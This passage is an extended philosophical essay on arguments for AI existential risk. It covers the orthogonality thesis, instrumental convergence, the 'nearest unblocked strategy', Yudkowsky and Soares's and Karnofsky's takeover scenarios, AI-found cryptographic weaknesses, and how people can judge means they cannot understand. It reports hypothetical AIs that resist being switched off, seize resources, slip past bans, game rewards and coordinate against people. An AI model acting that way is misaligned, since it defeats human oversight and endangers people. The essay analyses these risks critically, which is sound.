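Müller and Cannon call the set of things an agent treats as relevant to its problem a frame. A chess program's frame is the 64 squares and the rules. They discuss AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of a computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. It works out that more computing power would improve its play, that it needs electricity, and that it can't play if somebody switches it off. It might then study its opponents' psychology, and finally decide to take over the world's energy supplies or kill everyone. To reach these conclusions, it has to consider things beyond the board and the rules, which no actual chess program does.

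Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI that could escape human control would have to be more like the general, and they ask why an agent that can work out that electricity matters to its chess would never ask whether chess matters.

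They illustrate this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, and a list of 14 thoughts. The usual argument seems to assume that the program can have only four of these thoughts. The table paraphrases eight of the 14.

| Supposedly open to the program | Supposedly closed to it |
|---|---|
| I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
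| I can't win if somebody switches me off. | I am responsible for what I do. |
| Dominating the world would help me reach my goals. | Dominating the world might make others suffer. |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances. | Some things matter more than winning at Go. |

The thoughts on the left are good examples of means people might not foresee, because they fall outside the frame in which people expect a Go program to work. If Müller and Cannon are right, the AI systems best at finding such means would also be the most likely to reconsider their goals, which would make their inventiveness less alarming.

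But an AI can find surprising means without any ability to reflect. The program that evolved Thompson's circuit found one just by trying wirings and keeping the best. Müller and Cannon could fairly reply that Thompson had decided what the program could vary, so it could never have considered bribing him. Their claim concerns agents that work out for themselves what is relevant.

### Häggström's reply

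The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In a reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), he points out that all the reasoning in such scenarios serves the goal the AI started with. The chess computer gets to electricity by working out what would improve its chess, which doesn't require judging whether chess is worthwhile. Häggström can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he counts all intelligence as instrumental. The line between the two columns then looks much less arbitrary, because the thoughts on the left help to win games of Go and those on the right mostly don't.

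Häggström also separates being able to consider a thought from coming to accept it. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Another thought on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. For an agent that values only wins at Go, he says, negative utility means fewer wins. If the number of wins stays the same, killing everyone has zero utility, so the AI would be right to reject the thought.

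This is a strange way to read the sentence, which most people would take to be about human welfare. Häggström argues that even on that reading, the AI could learn that killing everyone would reduce the amount of pleasure in the world, or break one of the Ten Commandments, and carry on anyway because it cares only about Go.

Müller and Cannon met the same objection when they discussed their paper with readers online. They took the orthogonality thesis to mean that an AI can't even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better. One reader answered that the thesis doesn't limit what an agent can consider, and that an agent can consider a thought without being moved by it. The reader was right, at least about Bostrom, who had already suggested in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral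 thinking, but that its designers would still have to choose its original motivations.

### How would it compare two goals?

Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for deciding which goal is better, and its only standard is how many paperclips get made. If it switched to preserving ecosystems, it would make very few, so it keeps its original goal. Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would, perhaps depending on its design, but he thinks it would rarely change the goal as a result.

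An AI might change its goal if another agent made that the best way to achieve its current goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor finds, unless it changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maker agrees because this will result in more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, call these cases counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. Such cases don't contradict the weak version, which requires only that each combination be possible in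 some environment.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't move past its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

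The weakest point in his reply is his suggestion that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. But people may also have conflicting goals, and reflection may be how they settle the conflict. An AI with conflicting goals might have to do the same.

In a more recent paper, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. A critic adapted one of their examples in a forum discussion of the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose this goal unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue,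 and she leaves it half finished. By the paper's reasoning, she was not irrational on either day.

The critic replied that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she wouldn't get one. That reply is convincing if her goal is for the wall to end up blue, but less convincing if she only wants to satisfy whatever goals she has at the time. Southan accepted in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and said that the paper doesn't predict that an AI will drop its goals. So even if the paper is right, it shows only that an AI can change its goal without being irrational. Müller and Cannon also need a reason to expect that it would.

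### If there are objective moral truths

Moral truth could provide that reason. Häggström says his argument would fail if three disputed claims all held. The first is moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. The second is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which things those are. The third is a strong form of moral internalism, which says that an agent that knows what is right will necessarily do it. If all three held, the machine would presumably give up paperclips. Häggström is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but doesn't rule it out.

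The forum post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* defends the second claim. It argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and that if it can discover mathematical truths, it can discover moral ones too. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, claiming that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But a genuine moral agent is presumably one that acts on moral reasons, so this conclusion applies to a superintelligence only if it would act on them.

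The philosopher Leonard Dung doubts that a superintelligence would have to be moral. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) starts from the observation that intelligence and moral insight seem connected. In a summary of the paper, he gives the example that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. He allows that a superintelligence might answer questions about what one ought to do better than anyone else, but it still might not want to act on those answers.

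The third claim is meant to close this gap. According to a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accept or lean towards moral realism, and about 41 percent favour internalism. But Dung argues that internalism wouldn't make an AI safe even if it were true. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor's statements aren't sincere moral judgements. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

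Even an AI that acted on the true morality might not spare humanity. Bostrom pointed out that if the right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. He suggested letting it have nearly all of the accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for people and animals. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds that an AI that followed strict moral duties might never lie to people or kill them, but wouldn't necessarily care how well their lives went. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it.

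The answer may also lie between the two extremes. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Häggström that an AI's goal might shift as it reflects until it settles at an endpoint. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any goal could be an endpoint. If the Tall Order holds, there is only one. If there are a handful of endpoints, designers can't give an AI just any goal and expect it to last, but they could try to start it close to a good one.

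### Can any goal produce a highly capable AI?

People do change their goals on reflection, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would be different. He argues that a person's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. He also argues that AI systems may get their goals differently. In reinforcement learning, people specify a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward, including a pointless one. For example, some game-playing programs score highly by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. If the reward is the system's goal, then its goal and its skill are independent.

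Dung isn't sure how far this extends to other training methods, or whether the very broad abilities of a superintelligence could also come from almost any reward. There is some reason to doubt that they could. According to *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post, rewarding a program only for beating the video game Minecraft fails in practice, while programs rewarded for exploring and gathering resources are much more likely to win. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues similarly that animals' intelligence evolved to learn what they need to survive, and calls an absolute separation between intelligence and values unrealistic.

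These are good reasons to think that some goals go with high intelligence more easily than others, but they don't suggest that those goals are moral. A taste for exploring and collecting resources is close to what Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and he thinks it is part of the danger.

### What each side has to defend

Müller and Cannon's objection is reassuring only if an AI able to widen its frame would reflect on its final goals, reflection would change them, and the change would be good for people. The first claim is plausible, and Häggström partly accepts it. Müller and Cannon offer much less support for the other two. In the online discussion, they said that the results of reflection presumably wouldn't be random. A reader pointed out that an AI could also systematically come to see humans as evil. Another imagined an American and a Chinese nationalist who both become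 more intelligent without ever changing sides.

Others start from a similar premise and reach the opposite conclusion. In *Existentialist Risk*, an episode of Reid Blackman's podcast, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that general intelligence would leave an AI free to reject the values people gave it, so nobody could reliably align it with human values. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* argues that future systems based on language models are likely to reason about their goals too, and that their conclusions are very hard to predict. An AI that reflected on its goals might abandon good ones as well as bad ones.

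Defenders of the argument for existential risk have to show that an AI could escape control while it had a harmful goal and keep that goal long enough to act on it. They don't need to show that every goal is compatible with every level of intelligence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relies on the weaker premise that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Müller and Cannon conceded online that the argument's first premise may be stronger than necessary, since a risk may require only that an AI *could* get out of control.

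Häggström and Dung have the stronger argument about logic. Both premises can use "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means, provided that the skill extends beyond chess to the wider world. But neither has shown that the AI systems people actually build will have stable final goals, and Müller and Cannon are right that the usual argument often assumes this.

Both sides think AI could do serious harm. Häggström puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at very roughly 10 percent. Müller and Cannon say that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. Dung notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity without being superintelligent if it were better than people in a few strategically important fields.

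## What do means beyond human understanding add to the risk from AI?

A household locks its doors and windows against burglars because those are the ways in that it can think of. The locks work against a burglar with the same ideas, but not against one who knows that the roof tiles lift off. After a year without a break-in, the household still doesn't know which kind of burglar has been walking past.

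People who rely on safeguards against an AI may be in a similar position. The following argument assumes that the AI has a goal that conflicts with their interests and would keep that goal after reflecting on it.

1. People design a safeguard by listing the ways it could fail and blocking each of them.
2. An agent more capable than the designers has means that are not on their list.
3. The safeguard may therefore stop everything on the list and still fail.
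4. If an unlisted means would serve the agent's goal, the agent has a reason to use it, even if it harms people.
5. So people can't put an upper limit on the harm by imagining attacks and checking that each would fail.

Even if people can't rule out that an agent has a means they haven't listed, it may not have one that works. Some safeguards also block means that nobody has listed. For example, disconnecting a computer from all networks prevents every attack over the internet, including those nobody has imagined.

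This argument requires only that the means are unforeseen. A burglar who gets past a lock with a new trick still gets in, even if everyone understands the trick the next morning. Means that people wouldn't recognise add to the risk, because someone who saw the plan beforehand might let it go ahead. Whether people could ever understand the means makes little difference to the harm at the time.

The number of unlisted means matters more. If an agent has ten, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is just under 10 percent. With a hundred, it is 63 percent. But failed attempts can give the agent away. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 4 percent chance of getting the agent caught and stopped, the agent will succeed at most one time in five, however many means it has. A very capable agent might improve on those odds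 by predicting which one will work and trying only that one.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

In Yudkowsky's general version of this problem, people forbid an agent's favourite option, and the agent may then choose the most similar option that doesn't count as forbidden (Arbital, *Nearest unblocked strategy*).

In the entry's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. With more computing power, it can also consider giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from the score it gives that option. Suppose it had rated heroin at 90 points, cocaine at 88 and jokes at 10. The penalty lowers heroin to −10, and the AI's top-rated option is then cocaine rather than jokes.

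The programmers go on to ban every drug they know of, then new drugs, then getting others to supply drugs, then advertising them. The AI returns to the rubbish, and all seems well. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to change its goal against its will, and it thinks of altering people's brains directly.

Arbital gives three conditions for expecting this pattern. The agent has to choose options for their results, or search in some other way that would find similar options. The domain has to be too rich for people to list every option similar to a bad one. And people must be unable to tell the agent exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a player who may not use the centre square has no other square that works almost like it. Chess fails the third, because people can define winning exactly, so the program doesn't need a list of bad moves.

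People often behave this way too. When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, companies may switch to one that barely complies with the new law.

Attempts to repair KataGo, the Go program that an amateur learned to beat, had a similar result. Each round of training against the known attacks made the program harder to beat, but a new attacker still won more than half of its games.

One commenter on the entry replied that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something and then patch it with penalties, because that design is obviously bad. The commenter also thought that advanced AI might not pursue an explicitly written goal. Yudkowsky expected that even the commenter's preferred designs would at some point search a large set of options for the best one.

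The commenter correctly predicted that developers would train language models mostly on examples and feedback. A model that learns from those examples roughly what people mean by harm will also avoid harmful acts that nobody listed. But if it learns only the boundary of the list, a more capable version will find harmful acts just outside it. Researchers can test this on current models by training them to avoid some harmful acts and then checking how they treat similar ones. But a good result would cover only the acts that the model and its testers could think of at the time.

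### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They expect training to give it strange goals that leave no place for people, and they expect it to win any conflict, although they don't claim to know how. They compare this to chess, where a novice can predict that the engine Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

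Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and sums up their reasons for expecting a superintelligence to win a conflict with humanity. A superintelligence could use science that people haven't discovered, think much faster than people, remember more and copy itself within minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Three chapters of the book illustrate their argument with a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, they describe the technologies in the story's last chapter as speculative. They are more confident that a superintelligence's technology would come close to the physical limits.

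Both comparisons leave out what each side starts with. Stockfish begins each game with as many pieces as its opponent, and an ordinary club player could beat it if it had only a king and three pawns. The modern army beats the cavalry because it has a century of additional science and the factories to use it, not because its generals are cleverer. An AI would start on computers that people own, and it would have to acquire factories while people could still interfere. Kraus makes this point about Sable, arguing that people would have many chances to stop it from gaining power, for example with tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories.

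A superintelligence might well get past all of these obstacles. But to predict that it will, we have to estimate its starting position as well as its skill, which is harder when we don't know what means it could use.

### Is the argument unfalsifiable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, object that the book relies on parables instead of evidence. They don't expect anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they say a theory about training methods should also make testable predictions about earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. The book argues that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the AI to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a coworker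 who brings homemade cookies to the office, since some people who share food are poisoners.

This objection is mostly about goals. In a discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument can be a good reason for concern before it appears. Another pointed out that an AI's goals don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since even a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish goals could be a disaster.

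The claim about means is easier to test. If better searchers tend to win by moves that their opponents can't foresee, we should see this in games, markets and computer security, and we usually do. The prediction can also fail, as it did when an amateur beat KataGo. But the claim would be untestable if every defeat were taken to show only that the agent wasn't intelligent enough. To avoid that, anyone who predicts that an AI will win needs to say beforehand how large an advantage the AI needs and in which domain.

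The final prediction, that a superintelligence would kill everyone, can't be confirmed safely, and neither can the prediction that the first superintelligence will be harmless, because someone would have to build one to find out. This difficulty isn't evidence for either side, but it is a good reason to distrust great confidence. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. The possibility that an AI would use means humans don't understand can't by itself justify a figure like that.

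### Does fixing problems one at a time work?

Barnett and colleagues also argue that people can make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by using each version, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. In their view, this is why OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only until an AI is able to kill everyone, and that from then on every safeguard has to work the first time. As Kraus explains their position, relying on earlier fixes would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

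Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between before and after is so sharp. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through similar stages, in which people can observe and correct problems.

The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 can't settle this, because in the happiness example, too, each repair works until the AI has more options. It would be more useful to count the new kinds of misbehaviour that appear with each more capable model. If the number keeps falling, the repairs probably also work for options that nobody had listed. If it stays high, the developers are only fixing problems as they appear.

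Kraus found it implausible that, in Sable's story, an AI able to settle the Riemann hypothesis gets no real safety testing from its makers. In reality, Claude helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and around that time Anthropic and OpenAI were both testing unreleased models for their ability to break codes. Developers were therefore less careless than those in the story, although these tests were for a danger they already knew about.

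### Do unknown means license any conclusion?

If a superintelligence could do things that nobody can imagine, it may seem that people can claim anything about it. When a critic asks how it would get past some obstacle, the reply is that it would find a way. The same reply could be used to defend the claim that it could do something impossible, such as turn lead into gold with vinegar.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people are less ignorant than this. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on the book's website, they say that a scientist in 1850 could hardly have guessed many of the next century's inventions but wouldn't have been "totally helpless". Scientists have predicted some inventions decades before anyone built them.

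*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives two examples of successful predictions about technology. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder couldn't, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI says that it picked successes, and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failed predictions.

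It also proposes a way to reason about an agent whose moves nobody can predict. The method is to pick a technology, such as molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, and estimate how long a billion AIs would need to develop it if each were only as good as the best human experts. If they could do it within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too, even though nobody can say how. If they couldn't, people at least know which further ability the dispute depends on.

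This gives a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do. For an upper limit, people have to rely on physical law, mathematical proof and whatever they know about what the AI can reach. If their assumptions are true, these limits hold however inventive the AI is. For instance, the possibility of unknown means is no reason to expect a superintelligence to win at rock, paper, scissors against someone whose choices really are random.

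Between those limits, the possibility of unknown means should make people less certain about the risk, which could be higher or lower than they think. In 1850 nobody foresaw nuclear power, but inventors also underestimated the obstacles to perpetual motion machines and were still trying to build them. Unknown means are most likely to exist where many different routes lead to the goal and no known law blocks them all, which is true of getting through the defences of a large computer network but not of travelling faster than light.

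### Defenders can search too

People could use AI to find the unlisted means before a hostile AI does, just as a household could hire an expert burglar to test its house. Kraus points out that by the time a superintelligence exists, there may be billions of other capable AI agents as well as billions of people who want to stop it. Cheap AI systems could also check a more capable system's messages and memory for signs of a plot.

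Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep any of these agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead. Kraus replies that alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend, may be easier than they think, and that even imperfect alignment may be enough to prevent cooperation on that scale.

Even loyal AI defenders have the harder task in one respect, because an attacker needs only one way in, while they have to close every one, which takes time. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The companies also pointed out that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Defenders have the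 further advantage of owning the systems, so they can search them first and repair them without hiding.

In the incidents OpenAI published that year, its agents did things that nobody had authorised, but people could understand afterwards how they had done them. In one, models accidentally broke into another company's systems, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner. Slow reactions can evidently be a problem even when the means are easy to understand.

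### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

AIs might not need means beyond human understanding to defeat humanity. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs with roughly human abilities could do it by outnumbering people. He mentions Bostrom's argument about superintelligent plans and weapons but says the danger doesn't depend on it.

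His main reason is that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computers used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate, based on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for computers to run more copies.

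Karnofsky compares this to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People on Earth would be right to worry about them, even if they were no cleverer and could not get here.

He answers three objections. He thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some way to stop people from switching off the computers. Rival companies and governments would each have their own AIs, but this balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs preferred one another's goals to their owners' goals. He expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars have them too and that people can go from peace to fighting very quickly.

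Karnofsky makes the large assumption that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and leaves the reasons for other essays. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem showed that large numbers of AIs can cooperate on a task that people give them, but it is much less clear that AIs with different owners and instructions would secretly agree on a task of their own.

### What each argument has to assume

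| Argument | Goals | Access | Resources | Unknown means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unblocked strategy | One agent's goal differs from what people want | A wide choice of options | None in particular | Unforeseen ones are enough |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence keeps a goal with no place for people | It escapes its developers' control | Few at first, more as it invents technology | Probably some that people wouldn't recognise |
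| Karnofsky | A great many AIs share an aim and cooperate against people | AIs work throughout the economy, or find some other foothold | Computers for hundreds of millions of copies | None |

The first argument is the easiest to defend and has the mildest conclusion, since the harm could be anything from a nuisance to a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares, unlike Karnofsky, don't need to assume a huge population of AIs, because they argue that better ideas make up for small numbers.

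Unknown means therefore aren't necessary for a catastrophe, but they could make one possible with fewer AIs and fewer resources. People would also know less about what to watch if an agent had means they couldn't foresee, whereas with Karnofsky's AIs they could count computers, limit the number of copies and watch for large purchases.

Some risk remains even if no AI will have hostile goals and all three arguments fail for that reason. A criminal or a hostile government could use an obedient AI to find a means of harm that nobody has listed.

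### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Much of the internet's encryption depends on problems that are easy to create but apparently hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the two primes from the result, or proved that no fast way exists. Engineers choose keys long enough to resist the best attack they know of, and they trust those keys because experts have tried for decades to find a better attack and failed.

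*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described two new attacks that Anthropic researchers found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a message-signing method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

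The next findings did concern systems in use. On December 2, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

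Both companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic and OpenAI say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected because they use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move to those standards over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that a collapse of cryptography is not imminent.

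Outsiders can't check much of this. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies named no algorithm. They didn't say, for instance, whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics that protects bitcoin payments. The three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be accurate if the weaknesses are serious but few people can exploit them yet.

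This is a real example of the first three steps of the listed-means argument. People had protected important systems against every attack they knew of, and for years the protection seemed to work. But it depended partly on people not knowing about another way in, which had existed from the beginning. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third could probably do the same. Fixing them takes much longer than finding them, because organisations everywhere have to replace their software. If the affected methods encrypt messages, replacing them won't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

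The fourth step is missing, because the models found the weaknesses for researchers who were looking for them rather than in pursuit of goals of their own that conflicted with people's. The researchers understood the weaknesses well enough to say which standards don't share them, so although the means were unforeseen, there is no sign that they were beyond human understanding. The researchers also told the government first and kept the details secret, which a hostile finder would not have done.

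Secrecy also creates a risk. The Rupture Brief observes that two companies and the officials they consult now privately know where the internet's protections fail. Everyone else has to trust them to keep that knowledge safe and not to use it.

The new standards also rest on problems that nobody has proved hard, and HAWK, built for the same purpose, had already failed under attack by an AI. But the timing could be much worse. After the July findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that the world was already replacing its old methods and choosing new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought the methods that survive AI's attacks will deserve more confidence than the old ones did, unless AI breaks every hard problem that cryptographers have.

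### Permitting only known means

People could permit an AI to use only means they have already judged acceptable, instead of forbidding the bad ones they can think of. Arbital recommends a version of this, in which an AI works only within approved categories of plans. A new idea would then be blocked by default, even if the designers hadn't foreseen it. They would still have to describe the categories well enough to exclude anything dangerous.

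But much of what people hope for from AI also depends on means that nobody has thought of. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that a deeper understanding of the world brings more power both to improve it and to damage it. A model that can find an unknown weakness in a cipher can help people replace the cipher before anyone exploits the weakness. A model that knew enough biology to invent a new kind of treatment might also be able to invent a new kind of poison.

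A household that allowed only windows and shutters for cooling would be safe from dangerous cooling machines, but it would never get an air conditioner. Confining an AI to familiar means would have a similar drawback, and how much people would lose depends on the goal. Russell's estimate that AI could raise world output roughly tenfold assumes only existing technology, so an AI restricted in this way could still be very useful. It would help much less with a patient whose cure depends on undiscovered biology.

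## How can people judge a means they do not understand?

Suppose a stranger offers the 10th-century family an air conditioner driven by a waterwheel. They can't understand the design, but they have to decide whether to install it. They could stand in front of it and feel the air, or run it in the barn for a summer. They could ask the stranger to explain it, or try to find out whether he wishes them well. Or they could refuse any device they can't understand. Feeling cold air would show them that the machine cools, but not that its pipes hold propane, which can explode if it leaks near a candle.

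People who get a plan from an AI have much the same choices.

| Way of judging | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the result | Means that don't do what people asked for | Harm that nobody looks for or can see | Little, if the result is easy to measure |
| Test on a small scale | Common failures that show up quickly | Rare or slow harm, and harm that appears only at full scale | Time, and some risk to those who take part |
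| Demand an explanation | Means that work for the wrong reason | Explanations that are convincing but false | Good means that nobody can explain yet |
| Trust the agent's goals | Harmful means that nobody has thought of, if the goals are good | Hidden bad goals and honest mistakes | A way to verify goals, which nobody has |
| Allow only means people can follow | Plans that rely on a trick people can't see | Harmful plans that look good | Brilliant plans that look bad or pointless |

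### Drugs that worked before anyone could explain them

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors accepted both drugs because they helped patients.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals shouldn't turn down an accurate AI system just because nobody can explain its answers. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Medical theories are much less complete, so London trusts trials more than theories. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people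 at high risk of lung cancer. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because patients can die from a less accurate diagnosis. He would still restrict each system to the task that tests have shown it does accurately.

A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why that restriction matters. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in its data because hospitals usually send people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have sent home asthma patients who needed it. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, and that the mistake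 would be to use it to answer a different question. That is right, but testing its accuracy on past patients would not have revealed the danger, because somebody had to see what the network had learned about asthma and ask why.

An explanation can therefore catch something that a test misses, provided it gives the real reason. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and their colleagues distinguish interpretable systems from explainable ones, according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. An interpretable system is simple enough for people to read directly. An explainable system remains a black box, and its explanations come from a simpler model that imitates it. The simpler model may match most of the black box's answers and still give the wrong reason for a particular one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make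 doctors and AI more accurate together.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer London on practical grounds. Doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. This gives designers a reason to build the interpretable system, since an accurate one doesn't help anyone if doctors ignore it. Justin Blackman, reviewing the debate in 2025, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

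### What a trial can't show

About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the last and largest stage of trials fail there. Most of the failed drugs had a plausible theory behind them, so trials reveal many problems that are not apparent from the theory.

Trials work well for drugs because doctors prescribe the same drug many times and can stop if it proves harmful. Suppose a drug has a fatal side effect in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 1,000 people has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. But once a million people have taken the drug, about 100 will have died, and doctors can notice the pattern. This is a terrible way to learn about the side effect, but doctors can then protect later patients by no longer prescribing the drug.

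Suppose an AI proposes to cool the planet by releasing a microbe that spreads through the oceans on its own. Scientists could test it in a tank to see whether it poisons fish. But the tank couldn't show them how the microbe would evolve over fifty years in the open sea. They also have only one set of oceans to try it in, and nobody could recall the microbe if it did harm. A small trial can rule out some bad plans, but approving this one would mean trusting that the microbe will behave in the ocean as it did in the tank.

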